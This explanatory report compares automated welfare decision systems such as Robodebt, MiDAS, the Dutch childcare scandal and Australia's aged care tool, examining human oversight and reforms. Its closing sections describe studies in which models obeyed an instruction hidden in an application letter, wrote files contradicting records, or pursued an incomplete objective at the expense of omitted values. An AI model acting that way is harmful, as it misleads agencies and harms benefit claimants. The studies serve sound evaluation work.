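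In late November 2026, the committee's interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care and higher costs.

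The government has instead promised a review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. This could help people with a rare illness or unusual living situation, but it would do less for people with a common condition whose needs the algorithm consistently underestimates, because their circumstances would not be exceptional.

The government has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, and expects to publish the report and present it to Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the levels the algorithm assigns with those experienced clinicians would choose for the same people, they could produce the first estimate of how often it is wrong.

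## Where each system lost the human consideration

Australia's aged care tool loses the human consideration at the last step, when an assessor sees what is missing but cannot act on it. Other systems lost it earlier, when someone interpreted the law, designed a form, chose a formula or set an objective. The table compares the six cases, with separate rows for Arkansas and Idaho because their formulas failed in different ways.

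| System | Job | Omitted consideration | Where it dropped out | Wrong or harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculate debts | When people earned their income; illness and poverty | The formula averaged income, and files often had no record of illness | Often wrong, and harsh for people in crisis even if they owed money |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Find fraud | Whether the person meant to mislead | The form asked little about intent, and the rules could disregard the answer | Often wrong about fraud but right about an overpayment |
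| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Select claims to check and reclaim money | The size of the error and the family's ability to repay | The law, as officials and judges read it | Harsh, and also wrong under the court's 2019 reading |
| ARChoices, Arkansas | Set weekly hours of care | How long each task takes | The formula, which nurses could not overrule | Harsh, and wrong where the code mishandled a diagnosis |
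| Medicaid budgets, Idaho | Set yearly care budgets | Needs that past spending did not reflect | The formula and its poor data | Too low for 10% to 15% of people, by the state's estimate |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Choose applications to investigate | What an investigation does to the applicant | The objective, which counted all wrong flags equally | Wrong about the innocent people it flagged |
| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australia | Set home care funding | What an assessor notices beyond the scored answers | The assessor's lack of an override | Harsh where the answers are accurate; error rate unknown |

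Someone usually knew the fact the system left out. Centrelink had Leo's fortnightly reports, Dutch officials could see that Noor lacked proof of only €400, and an Arkansas nurse could see how long it took to help a person with muscle spasms. More data would not have helped these people unless the agencies also changed how they used it.

Some systems lost the same consideration in two places. For example, even if Michigan had asked a better question about intent, MiDAS could still have ignored the answer.

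Whether a decision is legally wrong or only harsh can also change, as it did for Noor's debt when the highest Dutch court reinterpreted the statute in 2019. An official who defends a harsh result as legally correct is relying on an interpretation that judges may later abandon.

### Was the software at fault?

Different scholars and inquiries blame the software, the law and politics, or organisations that stopped listening. One way to test each explanation is to imagine fixing only that cause and ask whether the person affected would still have received the same decision.

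Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts much of the blame on software. It says racial profiling was "baked into" the design of the risk model and led to the false fraud accusations. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which catalogues disputes over algorithms, also attributes the wrongful repayment demands to a discriminatory algorithm.

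But the Dutch scandal fits this explanation worst. If the tax authority had removed nationality from the model, Noor would still have owed €9,000. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) focuses on the risk model but cautions that the scandal was much broader and involved the tax authority's "complete working procedure". The model still mattered, because it affected which parents officials checked.

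Idaho fits the software explanation best. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) lists the state's budget formula among contested systems and notes that the court found it arbitrary. With complete and accurate records, the state could have calculated better budgets without changing the law. Even there, managers had decided to stop the planned tests and abolish the staff reviews that might have exposed the problem.

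### The same rules applied by hand

Staff applying each rule with a pencil and a calculator would have reached the same results. Leo's $26,000 divided by 26 would still be $1,000. A nurse following the 16-page Arkansas algorithm would have put each person in the same group, and a clerk in Idaho could have added up K.C.'s budget on paper. Australian staff ran the first version of Robodebt by hand, using the same averages.

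Manual work would have limited the number of people affected. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches. At the earlier pace of about 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all, so they would have had to choose which ones to pursue. ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* explains that the government had gradually automated data matching for decades while people continued to make the decisions. Robodebt automated the whole process, from the calculation to the debt notice.

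An official who handles files one at a time may also notice that a result is absurd, but this is a weak safeguard if the official believes the law requires that result. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) compares the Dutch scandal with one in Norway, where the welfare administration applied national rules that violated European law from at least 2012 to 2019. It wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments, and courts wrongly convicted 80 people of fraud. In Ireland, authorities unlawfully charged elderly care residents for nearly three decades despite many warnings. Bouwmeester attributes the Norwegian and Irish failures to how governments used the law, not to an algorithm.

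### Were the law and politics at fault?

Bouwmeester argues that these failures lasted so long partly because parliaments and courts did too little to restrain governments. Fenger and Simonse (2024), in *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state*, trace the Dutch scandal to a growing focus on fraud since the 1990s, which led to severe penalties even for administrative errors. The 2024 House of Representatives inquiry also held members of parliament and journalists responsible for driving the tougher policy.

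The aged care tool fits this explanation best, because its software already has an override function and a rule change would be enough to let an assessor choose a higher level. Michigan fits it worst, because the law there already treated an overpayment as fraud only if the person had knowingly misled the agency, and MiDAS left that consideration out. Lawmakers did make each false finding more damaging by allowing a penalty of four times the overpayment.

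The Dutch law is harder to judge. Three Dutch ombudsman organisations said existing laws gave the government enough room to solve people's problems (Dutch News, *Too many people are not being protected by the law, report says*, 2024). The court's change of course in 2019 supports them, since Parliament had not amended the statute. But before then, a caseworker who wanted to reduce Noor's debt would have had the highest court against her. A commission on the rule of law proposed letting agencies show a "red card" to a policy they cannot carry out.

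The Social Security Act required officials to consider fortnightly income, but ministers wanted savings. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt was "precisely responsive to the policy agenda" ministers had communicated, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Two inquiries disagree about how much of this was Scott Morrison's fault. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why officials no longer believed the plan needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) rejects that criticism. Morrison's portfolio submission contained 51 proposals, and ministers relied on short summaries and on senior officials' assurances. Every official who gave evidence on the point said Morrison had not told them to avoid legislation. The inquiries disagree about what a busy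 minister should notice, but they also applied different tests. The Anti-Corruption Commission was looking for dishonesty, while the Royal Commission was also judging how well he did his job.

### Had the organisations stopped listening?

Another explanation is that officials received warnings but had reasons to disregard them. Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026) argue in *Overlooking the obvious* that organisations take certain goals for granted and filter new information through them. In the Dutch childcare system, those goals were fighting fraud and upholding the principle that childcare is not free.

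When politicians and childcare associations objected to full repayment in the case of De Appelbloesem, a childcare provider, officials concluded that they only needed to explain the law better. In 2014 a proposal to reclaim only what parents had failed to pay was not adopted because officials did not want to suggest that childcare was free.

The division of work made this worse. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs saw parents' financial distress as an implementation problem for the tax authority. The tax authority thought its job was to carry out the law, so it dropped its objections when the ministry rejected them. Van der Heijden and Kuipers argue that this arrangement can produce inaction even when nobody intends it.

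Robodebt fits this explanation best. The department had its lawyers' advice, the results of a pilot and complaints from staff, any of which could have led it to stop. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* says the department dismissed frontline concerns and blamed the education system for people's failure to understand income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff. It thought independent legal advice would very likely have prevented ministers from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

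The same investigation found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson deliberately misled others, which is worse than having "stopped listening". Better channels for warnings offer little protection against people who put false information into them.

A failure to listen explains the Amsterdam case least well. The city looked for bias, invited criticism and stopped when the results were bad, although it had set aside the Participation Council's main objection. In the Dutch childcare case, a failure to listen can explain why the authority kept the all-or-nothing rule after 2014, but not why it chose the rule in 2009.

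### What savings targets rewarded

A savings target can make an inaccurate system look better than an accurate one. Suppose an agency has 1,000 mismatched records, and 300 of the people really owe $1,000 each. Officers can check every file at a cost of $200 each and find those 300 debts:

$300,000 − $200,000 = $100,000

An automated system costs $10 a file and bills 600 people for $1,000 each, including 300 who owe nothing:

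$600,000 − $10,000 = $590,000

The automated system appears to save almost six times as much, but $300,000 of that is money the agency has no right to keep. Refunding it would reduce the savings to $290,000, before the cost of appeals, lawyers and compensation. Neither calculation includes the distress of the 300 people.

Financial targets are on record for three of the systems:

| System | Target | Later result |
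|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Save $4.772 billion | Saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, before a settlement of up to $548.5 million in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare checks | Recover €25 million a year | At least €30,000 each for about 44,000 people, or €1.32 billion |
| Smart Check | Save €2.4 million a year | Cost about €535,000 before the city cancelled it |

The 2026 settlement raises Robodebt's net cost from $565 million to as much as $1.11 billion. The Dutch compensation is more than 50 times the annual recovery target, but that target covered only the extra checks, and some of the compensation went to people who may not have been victims.

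Jacob Priergaard's ANU research found that Australian governments had introduced new welfare compliance measures almost every year for 30 years. Each year, central departments asked agencies to find savings to offset new spending. The Department of Human Services delivered benefits but did not set policy, so it could offer savings only through greater efficiency or stricter enforcement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind projected savings and give the evidence to the Department of Finance for testing. These checks could expose a calculation that counts false debts as income. ANU considers the Commission's recommendations insufficient because agencies would still face the same yearly demand for savings, though it also says this pressure did not make Robodebt inevitable.

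The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry found a similar incentive. After budget cuts, agencies funded enforcement through "business cases" that depended on recovering wrongly paid benefits, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where none existed. Governments have good reason to recover real overpayments, since the money can support other people. But it is dangerous to count what an agency collects without subtracting what it later has to return or the harm it does.

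### What human caseworkers get wrong

Replacing these systems with officials who decided freely would not have guaranteed fairness. Dutch officials gave female students smaller grants and singled out families with Caribbean roots for fraud checks. Amsterdam's caseworkers showed their own biases, and Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved investigators.

*First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, defends the new tool by saying the previous system had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Laura Davy, the ANU public policy lecturer who wrote the article, accepts that this may be true but replies that people also need to be able to understand and challenge the new system's decisions.

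Officials can also disagree about the same person. Suppose four people need 16, 20, 20 and 24 hours of care a week. Some nurses are strict and others generous, and each sets the hours 4 too low or 4 too high. Their average error is 4 hours. A formula that gives everyone 20 hours does better:

(4 + 0 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2 hours

Now suppose the four people need 5, 20, 20 and 35 hours. The nurses' average error is still 4 hours, but the formula's is much larger:

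(15 + 0 + 0 + 15) ÷ 4 = 7.5 hours

The formula is consistent in both examples, but in the second it leaves one person 15 hours short. Standardisation works well when people in the same category have similar needs and officials' decisions vary a lot, but badly when those people differ in ways that an official can see and the formula leaves out.

Davy cites Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which argues that frontline public workers need discretion because rules are always incomplete. An agency can make its categories narrower, as Arkansas did when it began counting minutes per task, but some people will still not fit. If the agency lets officials adjust the result for those people, it has to accept some inconsistency.

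Another advantage of standard rules is that an agency can test them and correct a fault for everyone at once. Arkansas could fix its cerebral palsy error by changing the code, whereas a prejudice shared by many officials is harder to find and remove. But a single coding fault can harm hundreds of people before anyone notices.

A standard tool does not guarantee consistent decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study based on observations of caseworkers at a child welfare agency, found that faulty tools led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. Caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the disruption. They found a simple tool that tracked a case over time more useful than one that predicted an outcome.

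### People who never apply

Even a generous caseworker can help only the people whose cases reach her. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) draws on research showing that governments can use paperwork to discourage people from claiming benefits. Automation can remove some of that paperwork, as when Dutch software prepares a child benefit application for new parents.

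Suppose 1,000 families qualify for a payment but only 850 apply. Better decisions on those applications will not help the other 150 families, which may include parents who are too ill to fill in a form or do not know they qualify. If the agency can identify all 1,000 families from reliable records and pay them automatically, it will reach those whom no caseworker would have met.

Automatic payments can also create debts if the records are wrong or circumstances change. Childcare advances based on estimates created such debts for Dutch parents. A benefit that depends mainly on a birth record is therefore safer to pay automatically than one that depends on next year's income and childcare costs.

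## Who caught the failures, and how long it took

In most of these cases, someone inside the agency raised the problem before the system launched or within a few months afterward. Outside bodies usually took longer to reach a finding, and several agencies carried on for years after those findings.

| System | In use from | First internal warning | First outside finding | Halt, and who brought it about | Start to halt | Outside finding to halt |
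|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, department lawyers | 2016, appeal tribunal | November 2019, Federal Court cases | 4 years 4 months | At least 2 years 10 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Undated, an agency lawyer | September 2015, US Department of Labor | August 2015, agency director after staff reports | 1 year 10 months | Finding came after the halt |
| Dutch childcare reclaims | 2009 | 2009, the government's lawyer | 2013, National Ombudsman | October 2019, Council of State | About 10 years | About 6 years |
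| ARChoices | January 2016 | May 2016, the department's count of cuts | November 2016, federal court | May 2018, state court | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Idaho budgets | July 2011 | Undated, staff reviews | Undated, early order in the 2012 lawsuit | March 2016, federal court | 4 years 8 months | Unknown |
| Smart Check | April 2023 | Before the pilot, the city's bias test | March 2022, Participation Council | November 2023, the city official in charge | 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
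| Aged care tool without override | November 2025 | October 2025, warning to the minister | October 2026, Ombudsman | None by early December 2026 | 13 months so far | 1 month so far |

The table makes the early warnings look clearer than they were at the time. In 2009, for example, the Dutch government's lawyer preferred a reduced benefit but called the harsher reading of the law arguable. Agencies also hear many objections, and nobody goes back to collect the ones that proved unfounded. Halting a system did not always resolve the dispute. Arkansas brought its formula back after five months, and in 2024 the Idaho court was still pressing the state to carry out its settlement.

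Delay in catching a failure did the most damage where the software processed cases fastest. Robodebt reached most people after early 2017, with 681,292 reviews from then on, according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission. The appeal tribunal ruled averaging unlawful in March 2017, so the department could have spared many of these people by applying that ruling to everyone.

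Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, contrasts 20,000 debts a week under Robodebt with 20,000 a year when staff did the work. The weekly figure must describe a peak, because the scheme's 794,000 debts average about 3,500 a week, which is still nine times the earlier rate.

### What each overseer could see and compel

| Overseer | What they could see | What they could make an agency do |
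|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Their own wages, illness and letters | Review one decision, if they appealed |
| Frontline staff | Many files and recurring errors | Nothing, beyond reporting to managers |
| Appeal tribunals | One person's file | Change that person's decision |
| Legal aid lawyers | Many clients, and internal documents once they sued | Answer in court |
| Courts | The evidence the parties brought | Disclose a formula, stop using it or repay money |
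| Ombudsmen | Complaints and internal documents | Respond to recommendations |
| Auditors | Records from a whole system | Respond to recommendations |
| Data protection authorities | The personal data a model used | Pay a fine or stop using the data |
| Journalists | Leaks, public records and people's accounts | Nothing directly |
| Parliaments | What ministers and witnesses disclosed | Follow a new law |

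Frontline staff saw the errors first but had no power to stop them. Legal aid lawyers took the errors to judges, who had that power but saw only the disputes that someone brought to court. In Arkansas, the lawyers heard from about 100 people, noticed that the cuts had a common source, and used a lawsuit to examine the formula. Few of those people could have done this alone. In Australia, Robodebt letters gave no contact number during certain periods, so recipients sometimes could not even phone to ask about them, according to Community Legal Centres Australia.

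Most of the delay in stopping Robodebt came before anyone was in front of a judge. The scheme had been running for more than three and a half years when Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February 2019. Once a suitable case reached a court, the Australian government gave in quickly. Deanna Amato got court orders about five months after she sued. Carney gives an older example, a 1977 High Court ruling on unemployment payments withheld over the summer, which also took only months.

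An overseer's remit also limited what it looked for. The Dutch data protection authority could act on the use of nationality in the risk model, but not on the all-or-nothing rule, which was not a data protection matter. Michigan's auditors published their findings in 2016, after the agency had switched off automated fraud decisions. In Australia, a Centrelink worker leaked information to a journalist in January 2017, which helped bring back a manual step.

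### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten told Parliament as minister for government services that from 2016 onwards the appeal tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging. Carney, who made some of these rulings himself, counts about 210 first-level decisions against the scheme, none of which the government appealed.

The tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish its reasons. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have taken the dispute to a second level, where the findings would have become public. By accepting each defeat, the department avoided a ruling it would have had to apply to everybody. This also cost it little, since 210 losses at an average debt of about $4,070 come to roughly $855,000, while the government was demanding $1.763 billion.

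Few people reached the tribunal, which by Carney's calculation reviewed one debt in every 2,000. People first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider and then go through a second internal review. The department also delayed or refused to make the formal decision that a person needed to appeal. It did not label Robodebt cases in its records, so staff had to count them for the Royal Commission by searching files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings.

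The rulings also didn't reach the managers who could have acted on them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager of the appeals branch testified that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The branch only needed a way to pick out the cases the department had lost on a point of law, and the Royal Commission later recommended one.

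### Inquiries, judges and members of parliament

In January 2017 the department paused its online system to fix problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could demand internal documents, but its report that April described the scheme as consistent with legislative and policy requirements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and the system resumed. Officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Drawing on the Royal Commission, Carney adds that the Ombudsman's office doubted the scheme's legality but left those doubts out of its reports and did not use its strong powers. He blames a culture of "keeping in with government". The Ombudsman's inquiry did more harm than no inquiry would have, because both departments could cite it in the scheme's defence.

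The Dutch National Ombudsman saw the problem sooner. Bouwmeester lists a 2013 report on how reclaims affected vulnerable people, a 2015 report on the need to consider individual circumstances, and a 2017 report on the hardship caused when the tax authority stopped and reclaimed childcare benefit. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and for a long time only a few members of parliament took them up.

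After the Bulgarian fraud case of 2013, the government proposed tougher penalties. The Council of State warned that the proposal would weaken people's legal certainty and access to justice, and the state secretary for finance warned that innocent people could suffer. Most members of parliament who spoke wanted even stricter rules, and both chambers passed the law unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud. When members later asked for information about childcare benefits, ministers routinely refused, saying the documents contained officials' "personal opinions on policy".

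The courts could have protected parents without Parliament's help, but until 2019 the highest court sided with the tax authority. Bouwmeester notes that the authority also sometimes took years to process an objection, so a family could be in serious debt before any judge saw its case.

### Do officials correct bad advice?

Many reforms rely on an official to notice when the software is wrong, but researchers have found two opposite tendencies that can make this check less reliable. Automation bias is following a recommendation despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion is ignoring useful recommendations after seeing the software make a mistake.

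De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a technical fault in a risk-scoring tool at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, workers who took calls about possible neglect or abuse saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and decided whether to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the case was flagged as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

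Workers were more sceptical of mistaken flags, but still followed more than half of them. They investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later visits supported their judgement, as the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the rest.

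Scores that were too high were corrected less, except at the top of the scale. These errors are more worrying for a benefits agency, because acting on an inflated fraud score means investigating someone who has done nothing wrong.

The errors were not assigned at random, many were small, and the corrected score was only a prediction. The workers also had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. The Dutch officials who checked childcare applications could not see what had raised a score, and Australia's aged care assessors can see that a result looks wrong but are not allowed to change it.

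Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave Dutch participants a prediction and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment also found that people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater deference to the algorithm, but this time found no effect of stereotypes. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination; if so, that alertness could fade.

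Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of bias, in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This is unsurprising, since a biased recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check by comparing totals for whole groups, which a caseworker reviewing a single file cannot do.

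### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, reviews 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Requiring a human reviewer can therefore reassure the public without making decisions much safer, and let an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. When the tool fails, the agency can blame the reviewer.

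Green would require an agency to show, before launch, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The manual step in Robodebt fits his argument well, because the official used the same average, so the步 step only looked like a safeguard. In Michigan, investigators also failed to prevent many false fraud findings.

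The Allegheny study partly counters this, because workers there did catch some serious errors. Green's proposal also works on the system as a whole, but an older woman whose aged care level is wrong needs someone who can change it today. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person in the process can serve purposes other than accuracy, such as treating people with dignity or taking responsibility for the outcome. They want lawmakers to specify the purpose and give the person what that role requires.

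Advance approval also has weaknesses. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials removed the references to averaging. Smart Check passed several expert reviews, and its worst results appeared only in the live pilot. An agency would need approval before launch, a trial that could realistically be stopped, and a reviewer who can correct individual mistakes, because each catches errors that the others miss.

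### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness, bias and ease of use.

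Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because any social security lawyer could then have compared the averaging formula with the statute. An auditor could have done the same without waiting for a claimant to sue.

The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 numbered recommendations. It rejected the last, unnumbered one, which would have ended the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. According to Brookes in *Robodebt ruins*, it set aside more than $10 million for the legal framework and a revived Administrative Review Council, a watchdog for government decisions. A public consultation on the framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting the question of who would monitor and enforce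 the rules.

*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let officials override high-risk ones, and give people a fast right to review. Chaney argued that "Governments shouldn't wait for public complaints before checking a computer's homework". OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day it was introduced.

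Other changes have already taken effect. Carney asks whether they would stop a hypothetical scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality.

People might not find out how an automated system worked. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires agencies to disclose that they use automation for significant decisions, but not how the calculation works. Any details in cabinet documents would stay secret.

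Anyone who did appeal would now have a better chance of affecting other cases. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons for important decisions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers, departments or the review council. A department that receives such a report has three months to tell the council what it has done. Agencies also have a new legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

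The reforms have had mixed early results. In December 2024 the tribunal referred its first systemic problem, which concerned how Centrelink assigned earnings to fortnights. The department had already paused recovery of the affected debts, and the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but would act too slowly against a scheme that produces thousands of decisions a week. The recommendations that still need legislation would let someone inspect such a scheme before people start to appeal.

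Legal aid has no firm protection either. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider legal aid's public-interest role when setting its funding, but Carney warns that a future government could again bar legal aid commissions from bringing such cases.

### Dutch and European rules

The Netherlands has changed its benefits law and become more open about its algorithms. The hardship clause of July 2020 and the 2024 drafting instructions address the rigid law behind the childcare debts, although the clause leaves the power with a minister. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that some faults in the 2005 benefits law were still uncorrected nearly 20 years later, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*.

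In December 2022 the Dutch government also opened a national register in which public bodies describe their algorithms. A register can alert outsiders to a risk model, and an entry listing nationality as an indicator would have drawn questions years earlier. The register would have been less useful against the all-or-nothing rule, which came from officials' interpretation of the statute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An authority that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, tell people it is using the system, and assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it. Under the Act, the system must be designed so that those staff can disregard or override its output, and they should know about the danger of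 automation bias.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or by August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably cover the Dutch risk classification model and Smart Check, which both learned from past cases, but probably not a calculation like Robodebt's or the all-or-nothing reclaims of childcare benefit.

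## Which failures a more capable AI would repair, keep or worsen

Most of the systems in these cases processed numbers and checkbox answers, and could not use a doctor's letter, a nurse's note or a claimant's explanation. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can use all three when it reads case files and writes assessments or decisions.

A more capable AI would help most where a formula ignored a fact already on file. It would help less where nobody had recorded the fact, and very little where the law excluded it or an official had no power to act on it. If an agency rewards a system for only part of what matters, greater capability could make the harm worse.

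### Facts already on file

A language model could read the doctor's letter that Irene's agency had on file but its formula ignored. It could also flag to the official handling her case that she was in the hospital when her report was due. With a language model, Michigan could have kept the older questionnaire that let people answer in their own words, and a claimant could have explained that she had entered her take-home pay by mistake.

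An agency could also use a model to check its own software against the law. If Australia's employment department had done this each time the law changed, it might have avoided the 964 unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments.

Models can miss the important part of a long file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports on work with a large Canadian child welfare agency.

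The models could follow themes through a case over time, but they could not correctly identify which notes had information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases, where a simple formula is also most likely to leave something out.

A model may also read a relevant fact and do nothing with it. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten older models on the files of four simulated public services, including a hospital planning its ward cover. The files contained unfinished business such as pending reviews, gaps in the records and shortfalls that affected some groups more than others. With open-ended instructions, the models opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half.

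The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look at the files and see what needed doing. It dealt with some of the unfinished work in 87% of runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. None of the four services decided benefit claims, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, an agency can't assume that a model that opens a doctor's letter will take it into account.

### Missing facts, laws and powers

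Irene was too ill to write a letter, but a model could ask her why her report was late and follow up on her answer. Some help would require no judgement about hardship. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines SNAP, the largest US food aid programme, and notes that many people refused because of missed interviews or application errors are eligible. An assistant that flagged a missing payslip before the deadline could prevent some of these refusals.

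Asking the person works only if they see the question. Patti Jo Cahoo said she never saw Michigan's questionnaire, and she might not have seen a better one in the same online account. A language model might have repaired some of the records that Idaho could not use for its budget formula, but it could not have worked out from them how much care people had needed but never received.

The Dutch childcare scandal shows why better legal analysis might not be enough. The department chose the harsher reading of the law despite its own lawyer's advice, and it could have ignored the same advice from a model.

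Once an agency has set a rule, a capable model may apply it very consistently. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage refinancing applicant had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. The case included either a vivid account of housing insecurity and danger or a neutral passage of similar length. Across all the cases, the emotional stories had almost no effect on approvals, with an effect size of 0.003. Earlier studies of people found effect sizes of 0.3 to 0.8, although they used different tasks.

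The models also passed 82.2% of the checks in which the researchers changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, such as raising the credit score to 700. An agency would want to know why they failed the rest. Seven of the eight models followed an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless, so an agency would have to guard against hidden instructions in letters.

A model that isn't swayed by personal stories can keep a persuasive applicant from getting an unfair share when the story is irrelevant. But under the all-or-nothing rule, such a model would still have produced the €9,000 demand to Noor, even with details of her finances in its input. To change that result, someone would have to make her finances legally relevant.

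Australia's aged care assessors cannot change the funding level that an algorithm recommends. A language model might recommend a better level, especially if it could use the assessor's written observations. Assessors would still need the power to change a recommendation they thought was wrong.

### Rewarding only part of the job

An agency can give a system complete files and still set it the wrong goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem. A person values several features of the world and prefers more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. The person gives a machine an objective that counts some of these features and omits at least one. The machine then keeps changing the world to increase its score.

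If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will provably be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could raise its score by moving some resources from an omitted feature to a counted one.

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 staff hours a week. It spends x hours recovering money and y hours finding people in hardship, and the true value of its work is √x + √y. The square roots mean that the early hours on each task are worth more than the later ones. The agency uses a planning system to divide the hours but rewards it only for x:

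| Hours recovering money (x) | Hours finding hardship (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

From 20 to 50 hours, the reward and the true value rise together, so an early trial would look like a success. After 50 hours the true value falls, and after 80 it is lower than at the start. Managers who track only recovered money would see an improvement at every step.

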